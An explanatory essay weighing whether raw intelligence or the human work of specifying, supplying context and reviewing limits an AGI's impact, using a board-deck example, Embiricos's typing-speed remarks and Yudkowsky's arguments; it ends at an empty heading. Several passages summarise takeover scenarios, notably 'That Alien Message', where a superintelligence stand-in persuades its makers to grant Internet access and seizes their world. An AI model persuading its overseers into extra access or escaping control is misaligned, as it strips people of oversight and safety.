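# Does intelligence alone determine an AGI's impact, or does communication with humans set the limit?

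## What the question asks

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as a skilled person. The people who study and build AI disagree about how much and how fast an AGI would change the world, and part of that disagreement is about communication. However capable a system is, it does not start out knowing what a particular person wants or already knows, or what is happening at their firm. People have to supply that information and check the result. Some writers expect a sufficiently intelligent system to need little of this help, while others expect the hours people spend on it to limit an AGI's impact.

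*Model intelligence is no longer the constraint for automation*, an essay published after OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, uses the example of a slide deck for a board meeting. A finance director might ask an AI agent (a system that carries out many steps by itself, using tools such as files, code and the web) to make the deck for next week's meeting. What belongs in it depends on information, very little of which is general knowledge: the company's strategy, how long its cash will last, which risks the board cares about, what people said at the last meeting, and which topics are taboo.

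### Where the time goes

The director begins by specifying what she wants, probably briefly. *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (Fernandes et al., 2026) summarises earlier research in which people squeezed their intent into a short prompt, and the gap between what they meant and what the agent understood widened as tasks grew more complex. It also cites studies of charts in which models made consequential design choices that the user never noticed, which could also happen with the director's revenue slide. She may also not know yet what she wants. *Compass vs Railway Tracks* (2026), which examines how professionals hand long pieces of work to AI systems and to colleagues, cites research on crowdsourcing in which people often started with an ill-defined sense of their own needs. Some of the director's time therefore goes on working out what to ask for, and typing faster would not shorten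 that.

The system then reads old decks, pulls figures and drafts. It will find gaps in what it knows, such as whether the revenue slide should compare this year with last year or with the budget. In *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, Wang, Liu and Wang (2026) model an agent's choice between searching the records, asking the person, and working on the parts of the task that don't depend on the answer. In their model, each failed search makes it more likely that the records don't hold the answer. Suppose there is an even chance that the answer is in the files, and that each search has a 50% chance of finding it if it is there. Their formula then gives the first search a 25% chance of success, the second about 17% and the third 10%. At some point it is better to interrupt the director than to keep searching. They also show that an agent with plenty of other work can do better by asking sooner, because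 the reply can arrive while it is busy.

That leaves review, a person's check of the finished work. Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026), in *The Work Behind Delegation*, watched 19 experienced software developers give tasks from their own projects to coding agents, then had each developer draw a diagram of how they had supervised the work. They identified seven stages: planning, monitoring, waiting, review, corrective teaching, fixing things by hand, and sometimes updating the standing notes that the agent reads next time. Review included a fair amount of specifying what the developers wanted but had not yet told the agent. One developer said that the plan "cannot capture all of my intent", and that the agent's guesses became visible only once there was a result to look at. Another attributed most corrections to their own failure to communicate something. Because the study is qualitative and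 covers only programmers, it is a better guide to the order of the stages than to how long each one takes.

Suppose the deck takes 90 minutes: 25 for the director to write her brief, 10 for the system to do its work, 10 for her to answer its questions and 45 for her to review the result. If the system were ten times faster, the job would take 81 minutes. If the director's time were halved instead, it would take 50. On these numbers her time is the binding constraint, the input whose shortage limits the result. If the system's work took two days, her 80 minutes would hardly matter. A more capable system might also ask fewer questions and need less checking, and the two sides disagree mostly about how much of her time this would save.

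### Bits and context

The usual unit of information is the bit, the information gained by learning which of two equally likely things is true. If the system thinks the director is equally likely to want the cautious forecast or the optimistic one, her answer carries one bit. If it has read enough of her old decks to be 90% sure that she wants the cautious one, her answer carries a little under half a bit on average. So the number of bits she has to supply depends on what the system already knows or can guess, and intelligence can reduce that number by improving the guesses.

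Context means the facts about a particular person, firm or situation that a task depends on and that general knowledge doesn't supply. Some of it is in documents that an agent with access can read, and some is only in people's heads. In *The Intent Debt*, Osmani (2026) uses "intent debt" for the goals, constraints and reasons that a software team never wrote down, and argues that it is the only kind of debt agents can't clear for their owners.

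Tasks differ enormously in how much context they need. One problem at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad asked for the smallest number of rectangular tiles that will cover a 2,025-by-2,025 grid so that every row and every column has exactly one bare square. That statement contains everything a solver needs. According to *Model intelligence is no longer the constraint for automation*, this was the only problem in that year's contest that the AI models failed to solve, so in that case they lacked intelligence, not context. For the board deck, the essay guesses that a system ten times smarter, with the same limited context, would do a bit better but still not do well. A reader objected in a comment that people also get vague and incomplete instructions, yet they fill in what is missing, take some feedback and usually succeed. If a model can't do the same, the reader argued, it lacks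 intelligence.

### Three things people mean by "bandwidth"

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) surveys what AI systems would need to cooperate with people and with each other. It uses "bandwidth" in the engineer's sense, the amount of information a channel can carry per unit of time. In arguments about AGI, people use the word more loosely, for three quantities that can vary independently.

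The raw rate of speech or typing is closest to the engineer's sense. In December 2025, Alexander Embiricos, who leads product development for OpenAI's coding agent Codex, called human typing speed the "current underappreciated limiting factor", according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI Codex head says human typing speed is a bottleneck for AGI* (2025).

The amount of information a task requires doesn't depend on how fast it is sent. The grid problem takes a short paragraph to state in full. The board deck might take pages, and the director would still leave things out. Typing twice as fast would halve the time she needs to send a message, but it wouldn't shorten the message. The message can be shorter only if the system already knows more.

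Human attention is a separate limit. Wang and colleagues describe two Codex agents that work for the same person and get stuck at the same time. One is building a daily sales report and needs to know which time zone defines a business day. The other is building a checkout and needs to know whether a customer can combine a coupon with a loyalty discount. Either answer takes seconds to type, but both agents wait until the person looks. In Wang and colleagues' model, if the person is available in one period out of four, a lone question waits four periods on average (counting the one in which the answer comes), however fast the person types. They also ran 864 synthetic cases in which they changed only the rules for searching, asking and choosing which question to answer first. Their best practical rule reduced the combined penalty for delays, searches and interruptions by 18 to 31% on average,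 compared with three standard rules for when to ask. These percentages come from a stylised model and shouldn't be expected in an actual office, but they show that attention can be scarce even when typing speed doesn't matter.

Dafoe and colleagues distinguish latency, the delay in communication, from bandwidth. Signals take between three and 23 minutes to travel between Earth and Mars, so NASA's engineers send the Perseverance rover high-level guidance and let it do some of its own navigating. An AI agent that needs an answer from a director who is in meetings all afternoon waits longer than a signal takes to reach Mars.

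Embiricos moved between these meanings. He spoke of typing speed or "multi-tasking speed", then complained that somebody still has to review all the code unless agents check their own work. Multi-tasking and review both take attention, so his argument is more plausible than the headlines about typing made it seem.

### Three kinds of impact

Impact is the change a system makes in the world (output, discoveries, harm), as distinct from its score on tests. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It scores systems on ten equally weighted abilities, with GPT-4 at 27% and GPT-5 at 57%, but notes that the score does not directly predict automation or how AI spreads through the economy.

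Their definition also shows how hard it is to separate intelligence from communication. One of the ten abilities is storing long-term memories, which includes remembering a person's rules, preferences and corrections and applying them later without a reminder, so the director would have to tell such a system about the taboo topics only once. GPT-5 scored zero on storage in that 2025 test. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects this definition along with several others, and argues that measuring how quickly a system adapts to new tasks is more promising. On that measure, picking up a firm's ways from a few hints would arguably be part of intelligence, and the definition would partly settle the question. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes that the well-educated-adult definition leaves open whether performing well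 when prompted is enough. If it is, a system could count as an AGI and still do nothing until somebody prompts it.

The simplest kind of impact is speed on one task. The director gets her deck in 90 minutes instead of the two days her staff used to take. A claim about economic growth is much larger, because growth depends on millions of tasks. Many of them need attention from the same people, and some also need laboratories, building sites or permits. An agent could make every deck very quickly and still barely change growth if directors can review only so many decks.

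The third kind is the power to cause a catastrophe. The stages of the board deck may not apply here at all, since a system that acts against people's wishes doesn't need them to specify or approve its work. The argument for this risk usually involves takeoff, the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it, which writers describe by its speed. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion*, argued that vastly superhuman AI had a good chance of following human-level AI, and that an uncontrolled transition could destroy everything people value. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, calls a similar sequence almost the default story of AI progress today. In that sequence, AI systems take over AI research, each generation builds a better successor, and general superintelligence arrives shortly afterwards. Human communication could slow this down if the research needs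 people's time, but we can infer very little about whether it does from a limit on how many decks a firm can review.

People often confuse these kinds of claim. News reports described Embiricos as naming a bottleneck to AGI itself, which is a claim about whether anyone can build it. Lenny's Newsletter, which hosts the page for the podcast he spoke on, describes a bottleneck to "AGI-level productivity". That is a claim about output, and it is easier to defend.

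### The same argument in 2011

The dispute predates the systems it is now about. On 22 November 2011, *Criticisms of intelligence explosion* (lukeprog, 2011) began a list of objections on LessWrong, a forum where many arguments about superhuman AI first took shape. Two commenters, faul_sname and Logos01, disagreed about interfaces.

faul_sname thought the way people use computers horribly inefficient. A person turns a thought into a programming language, then into finger movements on a keyboard; the program runs and lights up pixels, and the person's visual system turns those back into shapes and then into meaning. A machine could skip most of these steps, and with them the limits of typing and of sight. Logos01 replied that the output would still need translating from one form into another, and that putting thoughts into language happens hardly any faster than speaking. He (or she) also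 called it a "deep myth" that an AGI would come already hooked into databases. Someone could build it that way, but nothing guaranteed it. faul_sname denied holding that belief, and answered that directness comes in degrees: a pocket calculator is a more direct interface than a service that takes queries by post and replies in four to six weeks, even if the answers are identical. Neither persuaded the other.

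Fifteen years on, faul_sname looks right about much of this. The agents that Park and colleagues studied explore a codebase, run commands and edit files without a keyboard. Logos01's caution holds up better for the director's firm, where half of what matters may never have been entered in a database. But they argued almost entirely about the raw rate of communication. They hardly discussed how much a task requires somebody to say, or whether anybody is free to say it.

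In another exchange under the same post, the commenter orthonormal argued that an AI able to improve itself could threaten humanity's existence without ever processing human language, for example by engineering nanotechnology. If so, a limit on conversation would not protect against that kind of system.

### Four answers

One answer is that intelligence is enough, because a sufficiently capable system will infer what people want from very little, find out most of the rest itself, and make so few mistakes that checking its work takes hardly any time. The other is that communication sets the limit, because some of the information a task needs isn't recorded anywhere and can't be inferred from what the system knows, so people have to supply it at human speed and then judge the result.

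Others accept that people are slow and conclude that the work can be done without them. Embiricos roughly agrees. Gülen (2025) reports in *OpenAI exec says your typing speed is the main bottleneck to AGI* that his remedy is to relieve people of both writing prompts and validating what the AI produces.

The last answer is that some other process, slower than both thinking and communicating, sets the limit. An AGI could give the board its slide deck in a second, but the factory proposed in it would still take three years to build. Two early versions of this answer appear in lukeprog's 2011 list. Jeff Hawkins, the computer designer and brain theorist, held that intelligent machines would need training in each domain of expertise, which takes time. Gordon Moore, the co-founder of Intel, doubted that machines would match what people do with their hands. lukeprog replied to Moore that robotics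 was making strong progress too.

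## The case that intelligence is enough

The best-known illustration of the view that intelligence is enough is *That Alien Message* (2008), a short story by Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He also argued for a version of this view in a technical report, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). In outline, the argument is that a more intelligent mind learns more from each bit of information it receives, is better at choosing what to look for, and finds plans that need less information.

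### Needing fewer bits

Some people can already infer a surprising amount from very little information. A LessWrong post, *Intelligence Is Not Magic, But Your Threshold For "Magic" Is Pretty Low*, describes Trevor Rainbolt, who is known for working out where photographs were taken. He correctly guessed Indonesia from a picture of plain blue sky, from which most people could have inferred nothing. However, an eight-minute video of his amazing guesses doesn't show how often he misses. In the comments, one reader imagined an AI that could copy any human ability it encountered and run many of them in parallel. Another asked why anyone should expect that, and whether any very clever person has several such gifts at once.

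More data can also make a less intelligent agent's decisions worse. *One if by Land, Two if by Sea* (2026) mathematically defines the value of perceiving something separately from the value of predicting what follows from it. Under these definitions, perception alone can have negative value, so an agent that sees something but can't work out its significance may do worse than one that never looked. Perception together with prediction never has negative value. If this applies to office work, the benefit a finance director gets from giving an agent all of her firm's files depends on how well the agent can use them.

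The second step is that a system can learn faster by choosing its own questions. Suppose the director's firm has an unwritten limit, somewhere between zero and $1 million, above which the board wants to approve a purchase. A system that can ask about any amount can halve the range with each question, so ten questions locate the limit to within about $1,000. A system that can only read the records of 100 past purchases, with amounts scattered evenly over the range, will on average narrow it to within about $20,000. Yudkowsky notes in a footnote that in some formal models, a learner that asks its own questions learns at a fundamentally different rate from one that only sees answers to questions already asked.

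An abler system should also know when a question isn't worth asking. The standard tool is the value of information, which *Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents* (2013) defines as the difference between an agent's expected utility before and after it receives the information. Suppose the wrong forecast in the board deck would cause the director 40 minutes of rework, and answering a question would take her two minutes. If the system is 50% sure which forecast she wants, guessing causes 20 minutes of rework on average, so it should ask. At 90%, the average is four minutes, and it should still ask. At 97%, the average is 1.2 minutes, so it should go ahead without asking. The director knows just as much in each case, but her answer is worth less to the system as its guesses improve.

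*Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents* adds that an agent with limited computing power can also gain from a conversation by learning a better method. This is why a novice accountant gains a lot from an hour with an expert. A system that already has better methods than the director would have little to learn from hers, and would need only her facts and preferences.

The last step is to avoid needing the answer. The system could put both forecasts on the slide, so it wouldn't matter which one she preferred. It could choose a layout she can change in a few seconds if the guess is wrong. A good human assistant does this all the time, and it seems reasonable to expect a more capable system to find more of these opportunities, including some that nobody at the firm would have thought of.

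### A message at one bit per second

*That Alien Message* takes place in a world where the average IQ is 140 and potential Einsteins are one in a thousand instead of one in a million. One night, a single star every second starts becoming either 256 times brighter or 256 times dimmer, and the changes look synchronised only from Earth. Each change carries one bit, so humanity is receiving one bit per second.

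The sequence shows structure almost at once. Of the first 16 bits, 12 are "bright". The second group of 32 bits differs from the first in only seven places, whereas two random strings would differ in about 16. After about four and a half hours, at the 16,385th bit, the sequence starts to repeat itself approximately. Since 16,384 is 512 times 32, people infer that the data form a grid with rows of 512 cells, each 32 bits long. The first cell closely resembles both the cell beside it and the one below it (six bits differ), as one would expect in a picture.

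The stars stop after 256 rows. The whole message is 32 × 512 × 256 = 4,194,304 bits, which takes about seven weeks to arrive. That is half a megabyte, less than many phone photos. By then people have noticed that cells resemble their neighbours more closely along the rows than down the columns, so the grid can't be an ordinary flat picture. After years of work, people have two main theories. One is that the grid is a projection from a five-dimensional space in which three dimensions behave differently from the other two. The other is that it encodes a cellular automaton, a grid whose cells change step by step according to a fixed rule.

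To avoid fooling themselves, they sometimes show the first 32 rows to brilliant students who have never seen the message and have them predict the remaining 224. Both theories survive this test. Ten years later a second grid begins to arrive, and within 128 bits, or about two minutes, it clearly doesn't look like the next step of any of the leading automata. It does fit small movements in the five-dimensional space. The third grid shows how the movements change, which forces a major revision of the physics. The fourth adds little, and the fifth, sixth and seventh look about as expected. From fewer than 30 million bits, people have worked out a good part of the physics of another universe.

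Later in the story, the senders turn out to be rather dim beings running our universe as a simulation. Humanity eventually gains control of their world, partly by talking them into granting Internet access. This takes half a billion years of human time, which is three days for the aliens. Humanity is meant to represent a superintelligent AI, and the aliens represent the AI's makers.

Yudkowsky invented the message, so he could make sure it contained enough to decode. The story can make the idea vivid, but it can't be evidence that real data contain as much information. It also combines quality of thought with an enormous amount of time. By the story's figures, the ten years between two grids last about five milliseconds for the aliens. One detail fits awkwardly with the view that intelligence is enough: people wait a million years for the aliens to tell them how to signal back, even though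 they understood much of the aliens' physics long before then.

### Three frames of a falling apple

Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein used his data very inefficiently. He then claims, and readers have argued about it ever since, that a superintelligence that updated its beliefs perfectly and watched a falling apple through a webcam would have invented general relativity by the third frame. General relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity as the curvature of space and time, would be "perhaps not the dominant hypothesis", since Newton's mechanics might rank higher, but the system would be seriously considering it. It would need the third frame because two positions give only a speed, and a third shows whether the speed is changing. He adds that the first frame might be enough if it also showed a bent blade of grass.

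He accepts that there is a limit to what anyone can deduce from finite data. On average, one bit can eliminate at most half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by their probability. Thirty bits that each eliminate half can single out one possibility among about a billion. A redundant message contains no more information than its compressed version, and a bit provides no information about a quantity with which it has no correlation. He argues that this limit is still far above anything that people do.

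Yudkowsky's ideal is Solomonoff induction, a formal method that considers every hypothesis a computer could run. Each hypothesis starts with a weight that halves for every extra bit in the program needed to state it, so simple laws start with far more weight than complicated ones. Evidence then shifts the weights. A law that takes 500 bits to state starts with a weight of around 1 in 2<sup>500</sup>, and roughly 500 bits of relevant evidence could make it the leading hypothesis. Nobody could carry this out because it needs infinite computing power. Yudkowsky uses it to show how much room there is for reasoning better than humans do, and says he would bet, at modest odds, against even a superintelligence coming close to it.

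### A civilisation in a locked box

Yudkowsky makes a more careful argument in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, which is mainly about whether a self-improving AI would gain enough from each improvement to keep going. He considers the objection that fast thinking is useless without fast sensors and fast hands, and grants that it holds in some fields. Astronomers who thought twice as fast might gain little, he writes, because they would still have to wait for telescope time. High-energy physicists likewise have to wait for particle accelerators, but progress in theoretical mathematics, at least in 2013, depended almost entirely on how fast mathematicians could think.

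He suspects that most research is closer to mathematics in this respect. Nobody would switch off an accelerator at night, but most laboratories close so that the researchers can sleep, which suggests that thinking is scarcer than instruments. This doesn't quite follow, since a closed laboratory also has nobody to do the manual work. He also argues that slow human thought has left little reason to build faster instruments, and that money would go into them as soon as they became the main obstacle. But building instruments takes longer than rewriting software, so he concedes that the bandwidth of sensors and manipulators might still limit an AI over short periods.

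His main reply is that people are "overwhelmingly inefficient" at using the evidence they already have to narrow down the possibilities, and that a modern AI would start with a vast store of evidence. Smarter scientists might also ask better questions. He therefore imagines an entire human civilisation in a locked box, rather than a poor blind spirit. The civilisation draws every inference it can from each bit it receives, and plans how to use its few outgoing messages to get faster ways of acting.

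One of Yudkowsky's examples was that if a system could work out the shapes of proteins by thought alone, molecular nanotechnology would be liable to follow very soon. AlphaFold, a program from Google DeepMind, has since predicted the shapes of a huge number of proteins, and no such technology has followed. Yudkowsky could fairly answer that AlphaFold is a specialised tool and that he was describing what a superintelligence would do with the same ability. Still, the rest of the work of building nanotechnology remained after AlphaFold solved the part that looked purely cognitive.

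The report also contains an argument that much of what looks like intelligence is communication. Humans went to the Moon and chimpanzees didn't, but there are far more humans, and they can share what they know. If language and writing account for most of the difference, a better brain alone may matter less than the comparison suggests. Yudkowsky replies that chimpanzees would probably never understand linear algebra even if they could transfer skills directly between brains, so both factors were necessary. He adds that humans may be only slightly past the threshold of good communication. AI systems could copy whole skills or states of mind to each other, while people have to rely on speech.

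Yudkowsky illustrates this with a chess game. In 1999 Garry Kasparov played online against a World Team of more than 50,000 people, about 5,000 of whom voted on a typical move. Kasparov won after 62 moves. Yudkowsky takes this to show how badly thousands of brains combine when only speech and argument connect them. He later added that Kasparov had been reading the team's forum during the game, which weakens the evidence substantially. If he is right anyway, better-connected AGIs would remove the communication limit between the minds doing the work, but the director would still have to tell a thousand perfectly coordinated agents what her board is like.

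### What the apple doesn't show

In 2023 a computational physicist examined the apple claim at length in *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* He concedes that a first image rules out an enormous number of possible worlds, a second might reveal solid objects in three dimensions, and a third makes theories of acceleration possible. Further images soon add little, because frame 21 contains almost nothing that wasn't in the first 20. The number of pixels doesn't determine the amount of information either, since a 400-megapixel camera with its lens cap on records hardly any.

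His best argument is that an apple's fall shows no sign that masses attract each other. The gravitational force between two 0.1 kg apples half a metre apart is about two trillionths of a newton, enough to move each apple roughly a billionth of a metre in ten seconds. (He gives a tenth of that distance, apparently because of an arithmetic slip, but this doesn't affect his point.) A gentle breeze pushes about ten billion times harder. The webcam shows two objects falling side by side with no visible effect on each other. To explain this by mutual attraction, the system would have to assume an unseen object about 25 orders of magnitude heavier than anything in the picture. It would be simpler to suppose that the ground pulls on things with a constant force, or that the camera is in an accelerating spaceship.

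Choosing Einstein over Newton is harder still. The deciding evidence was a discrepancy of about a hundredth of a degree per century in Mercury's orbit, and the bending of starlight near the Sun, which astronomers photographed during an eclipse. The physicist also reveals that the pictures of the apple and the grass in his post are computer graphics, made by programs that contain neither theory. He concludes that some deductions need suitable observations, and often purpose-built equipment. But he accepts that an AI could have found the laws of physics from the same experiments far faster than people did.

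One of several commenters who defended Yudkowsky pointed out that general relativity and Newton's theory predict almost the same force between ordinary objects, so observing that force favours neither. There is then reason to prefer Newton's theory only if it is simpler, and Einstein's equations might look just as simple to a mind that had fully explored the mathematics of curved spaces. The physicist answered that Einstein's theory becomes natural once you know about electromagnetism and the constant speed of light, and three frames of an apple reveal neither. The commenter didn't defend the claim about three frames and suspected it might be an overstatement.

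Another reply is that a few images contain far more information than it takes to state the laws of physics. One commenter cited an estimate by Yudkowsky that the laws take about 500 bits, and another guessed less than a kilobyte, while a few images contain megabytes. But a theory also has to explain how the laws produce the particular pixels in those images, so it has to describe a camera, a planet of a certain size and a tree that grows apples. A third commenter pointed out that these "bridge rules" are much more complex than the laws, though nobody in the discussion had a firm figure for them.

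Yudkowsky's claim is easier to defend if we read it literally. He said that the system would be considering the hypothesis, which is much weaker than saying it would know the hypothesis was true. If two theories predict the same three frames, seeing those frames doesn't change the odds between them. A superintelligence might therefore think of general relativity very early but have no reason to prefer it until it saw something like Mercury's orbit. This hardly matters for an actual AGI, which would start with the physics textbooks. The need for suitable observations applies to the director's deck as much as to the apple. A system that reads a thousand old decks from the same template may learn little more from the last 900.

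### Diminishing returns

Some critics argue that extra accuracy brings smaller and smaller gains. Suppose an insurer must pay out $1 million if a customer makes a claim, and the customer will pay at most $100,000 for the policy. If the insurer is 90% sure that there will be no claim, it breaks even on average. At 99%, it expects to make $90,000. Each further tenfold reduction in errors adds only a tenth as much as the one before, so going to 99.9% adds $9,000 and going to 99.99% adds another $900.

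The arithmetic is right, but it describes one bet with a fixed prize. A more accurate insurer would look for risks that its competitors couldn't price at all, rather than keep selling to the same customers for slightly more profit. Even on a single task, the returns needn't diminish from the start. Suppose the board deck involves 50 independent choices, and the director has to check everything unless the system gets all of them right. At 90% accuracy per choice, it produces a flawless deck about once in 200 attempts. At 99% it succeeds 61% of the time, and at 99.9% about 95% of the time. The improvement from 90% to 99% spares the director a full check on most decks. Beyond 99.9%, little is left to gain on that deck, although a job with 5,000 choices would need the extra accuracy.

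So returns start to diminish at different points for different jobs, and the insurance example doesn't show how close human work is to those points. The objection is strongest where accuracy stops rising because the information needed to improve it doesn't exist or hasn't reached the system.

### Twelve bounces

Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, argue that chaos limits how accurate some predictions can be, however intelligent the predictor is. In a chaotic system, small uncertainties grow exponentially. Weather forecasts, for example, are good for a few days, but after about ten days they do worse than looking up the usual weather for the time of year.

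AI Impacts, the research group that published the essay, uses the example of a simplified pinball table. The ball bounces between three round disks on a flat, frictionless table. Each disk has a radius of 2 cm and is at least 5 cm from the next. If the ball's path is off by a tiny distance, it hits the disk's curved edge at a slightly different angle, and the reflection doubles that difference. The two possible paths then spread apart over the next 5 cm. For disks of radius R a distance L apart, each bounce multiplies the error by at least 2L/R, which here is 5.

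After 12 bounces, an error has grown by a factor of 5<sup>12</sup>, or about 244 million. An initial error the size of an atom, 10<sup>−10</sup> metres, has become 2.4 cm, which is more than the radius of a disk, so nobody can tell whether the ball will hit the disk. A player who placed the ball to within a tenth of a millimetre could predict about three bounces, and a millionfold improvement in precision would add only about nine more.

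The quantum limit on how precisely something as heavy as a pinball can be placed is far smaller than the width of an atom, the limit AI Impacts gives. But the error grows so fast that even a limit a million times smaller than an atom would only raise the number of predictable bounces from about 12 to about 21.

One reply is that a good planner doesn't rely on predictions of this kind. Professional pinball players, as described on the pinball page, don't try to foresee a long series of bounces. They catch the ball on a flipper and send it up a ramp that scores well and returns it to the flipper, which keeps it out of the chaotic part of the table. Similarly, people with roofs stay dry without having to forecast which day it will rain. A superintelligence could also look for a plan that works however the unpredictable parts turn out, and it might find many that people have missed. Heninger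 and Johnson themselves say that the statistics of a chaotic system are often predictable even when its exact path isn't.

This reply convincingly answers the claim that chaos makes intelligence useless, but controlling something unpredictable usually takes a steady supply of fresh observations. The pinball player has to watch the ball and hit it again and again. If the unpredictable thing is a person, those observations may take up her time. An agent that can't predict the director's reactions can show her drafts more often, which is sensible but requires more communication. A planner also can't avoid the unpredictable part if it is the goal itself. If the task is to present whatever the board decides on Thursday morning, the system has to find out what the board decided.

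### Laws and particulars

A commenter on *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* made a comparison with astronomy that helps sort these cases. Astronomers can use faint light alone to detect planets around other stars, work out what stars are made of, and guess at the climate of distant worlds. But they can't tell where the islands are on those planets, or what any inhabitants find beautiful.

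A general law leaves evidence everywhere, because everything obeys it. A physicist who misses one falling apple can watch another, and orbits and tides carry information about the same law. The law is also short, so relatively few bits can identify it. That is why the readers in *That Alien Message* made such progress, and why it's plausible that a very capable system would need little help with physics, programming or the general principles of accounting. The habits of a profession are somewhat like laws too. A system that has read many board decks will know roughly what finance directors want without hearing from the one it is working for.

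Suppose a client cancelled a contract last week and gave the director one of eight equally likely reasons, in a conversation that nobody recorded. The system needs three bits of information to identify the reason, and it can't get them by thinking. Yudkowsky's own rules imply this, since a bit conveys nothing about a quantity with which it has no correlation. *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012) makes a similar point in arguing that if intelligence has an upper limit, as it does in perfectly played chess, then minds beyond that limit can differ only in their speed and the information available to them.

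Many particulars do leave traces, however. If the client had sent three emails complaining about late deliveries, the eight reasons would no longer be equally likely, and a good reader might need only a fraction of a bit more information. The director's next message to the warehouse might reveal the reason. Experiments are needed to show how well current systems use such traces, but in principle intelligence can infer a lot from them, probably more than people expect. Without any trace, a superintelligence has the same one-in-eight chance as a careless guesser, though it would know it was guessing. The director could supply the missing three bits in a few seconds, if the system realised there was something to ask and she was free to answer.

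## The case that communication is the limit

A person can supply a few bits of information in seconds, but an AI system that helped with everything the person did might need more every few minutes, all day. Embiricos, head of product for Codex, had roughly this problem in mind when he named human typing speed as a limit on AI.

### A thousand prompts a day

Embiricos's own words were more cautious than the headlines. In the podcast excerpts on Refound's page *Alexander Embiricos*, he starts to name "the current limiting factor", then interrupts himself to say that there are many. The notes for the episode, Lenny's Podcast's *Why humans are AI's biggest bottleneck (and what's coming in 2026)*, omit this hedge and call typing speed "the real bottleneck", rather than the models' capability.

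According to a summary of the episode by Podcasts Distilled (2025), Embiricos said that the average user prompts an AI tens of times a day but might benefit from its help thousands of times. At 40 words a minute, typing a thousand 20-word prompts would take eight hours and 20 minutes. Spending a minute looking at each result would add almost 17 hours. Typing twice as fast would save about four of these 25 hours.

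So it makes sense that his remedy is to make agents "default useful" rather than to speed up typing. Such agents would notice what a person is trying to do and help without a prompt. His example of an existing product is the autocomplete in programming tools, which offers suggestions unasked. A wrong suggestion isn't very annoying because a programmer can reject it at a glance. A finance director who received an unrequested board deck would need much longer to judge whether it was any good.

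The second part of his remedy is for agents to check their own work. When an agent can't test what it has built, Embiricos suggests asking it why, telling it to fix the problem, and repeating this until it can. *Lessons from Alex Embiricos*, Buteau's summary of several interviews, reports that OpenAI uses Codex to review almost all of its new code automatically, but that Embiricos keeps humans responsible for deciding what goes into the product. He also recommends that people review an agent's plan before it writes any code, since mistakes are easier to correct then.

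He expected startups to see a steep rise in productivity from 2026 as agents became more self-sufficient, and larger companies to follow over the next few years. He thought AGI would arrive when the same rise reached the AI laboratories. On this view, typing speed could hold back AGI because slow prompting and checking slow down the people who build it.

Embiricos gave a practitioner's judgement, without measurements, about a product his company sells. His experience also comes mainly from programming, where a computer can run the result to test whether it works. The programmer Armin Ronacher argued in February 2026 that review will remain a limit even there. If machines can't be accountable, a person still has to understand the code well enough to answer for it. This would take time even if the code had passed the strictest check a machine can make and contained no mistakes. One response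 he describes is to reduce the number of changes that people have to review. The open-source project Pi, for example, automatically closes proposed changes unless they come from trusted people.

### Specification, context and solver

*Model intelligence is no longer the constraint for automation* argues more generally that every task has a "latent intent", the complete set of requirements that a correct result would meet, whether or not anybody has stated them. Doing the task takes context, a specification (an attempt to put the intent into words), and a solver (the model with its tools). The solver has to infer whatever the specification leaves uncertain, called the "specification gap", from its general knowledge and any context it has.

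A request for a board deck leaves a very large gap, while the Olympiad problem about tiles has none. Feedback on the deck is also slow and subjective, whereas anyone who knows the mathematics can check a proof. The essay concludes that a smarter solver brings only an "asymptotic" improvement, approaching a ceiling set by the specification and the context.

Suppose the deck depends on 20 choices. The files contain the answers to 12 of them. Nobody wrote down the answers to the other eight, and each has four equally plausible options. A system that gets 90% of the first 12 right and guesses the other eight makes about 13 good choices. A system that reads the files perfectly but still has to guess those eight makes 14. If the director told the weaker system the eight missing answers, and it applied them with the same 90% accuracy, it would make 18. In this example, giving the system the missing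 information helps far more than making it more intelligent.

The essay then considers a company run by 90% agents and 10% humans, which might have thousands of interdependent workflows. People would have to write and update a specification for each workflow and keep supplying it with context. The essay calls this impossible with the models of 2025. In the short term, it recommends recording meetings and decisions, getting data out of local spreadsheets, and giving agents better memories. The longer-term hope is for models that keep learning from a firm's private material, so that they can infer specifications "the way people do after enough repetitions".

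It classes mathematics and coding as easy targets because they have standard specifications, little local context and quick checks, and it classes sales, compliance and product strategy as hard ones. Coding may not be entirely an easy target, because the developers in Park and colleagues' study left much unsaid until they saw a result.

### Is guessing the rest part of intelligence?

The reader who objected that people cope with vague instructions also noted that models of the time often fell short of what a person would achieve, even after several rounds of feedback and extra information. The reader took this as clear evidence that the models still lacked intelligence.

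The objection to the example of the 20 choices is that the four options for each choice are not equally plausible. A shrewd system might get half of the eight unwritten choices right, which would raise the total from 14 to 16. If it got 90% of them right, the total would be about 19, and the director would hardly need to say anything. The ceiling therefore depends on how well the solver can guess as well as on the specification and the files. The essay allows for this in its claim that solvers use their general knowledge to fill the gap. A footnote also raises the question of what it would mean for an AI to be ten times more intelligent without having any context.

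But the comparison with people is not quite fair, because an assistant who has worked for the director for five years already has the context she needs to make a good deck from a one-line request. A brilliant temp on his first day, given the same line and files, would probably make a poor one. To show that a model lacks intelligence, we would have to compare it with the temp. Feedback is also a form of communication, so if people succeed only after several rounds of it, that partly supports the essay.

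The objection holds for failures where the system had everything it needed. The comments mention GPT-5 getting a comparison of 5.11 with 5.9 wrong, and more context would not fix that. A system that doesn't improve when someone tells it what is wrong also has a problem with intelligence, or at least with learning. The essay's long-term remedy, models that learn a firm's ways through repetition, would be an advance in intelligence by many definitions. The objection fails for choices that left no trace in anything the system can access, like the client's unrecorded reason for cancelling. The essay's title is therefore too strong, but its main point is sound for the part of a task that depends on such choices.

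### Knowledge that stays where it is

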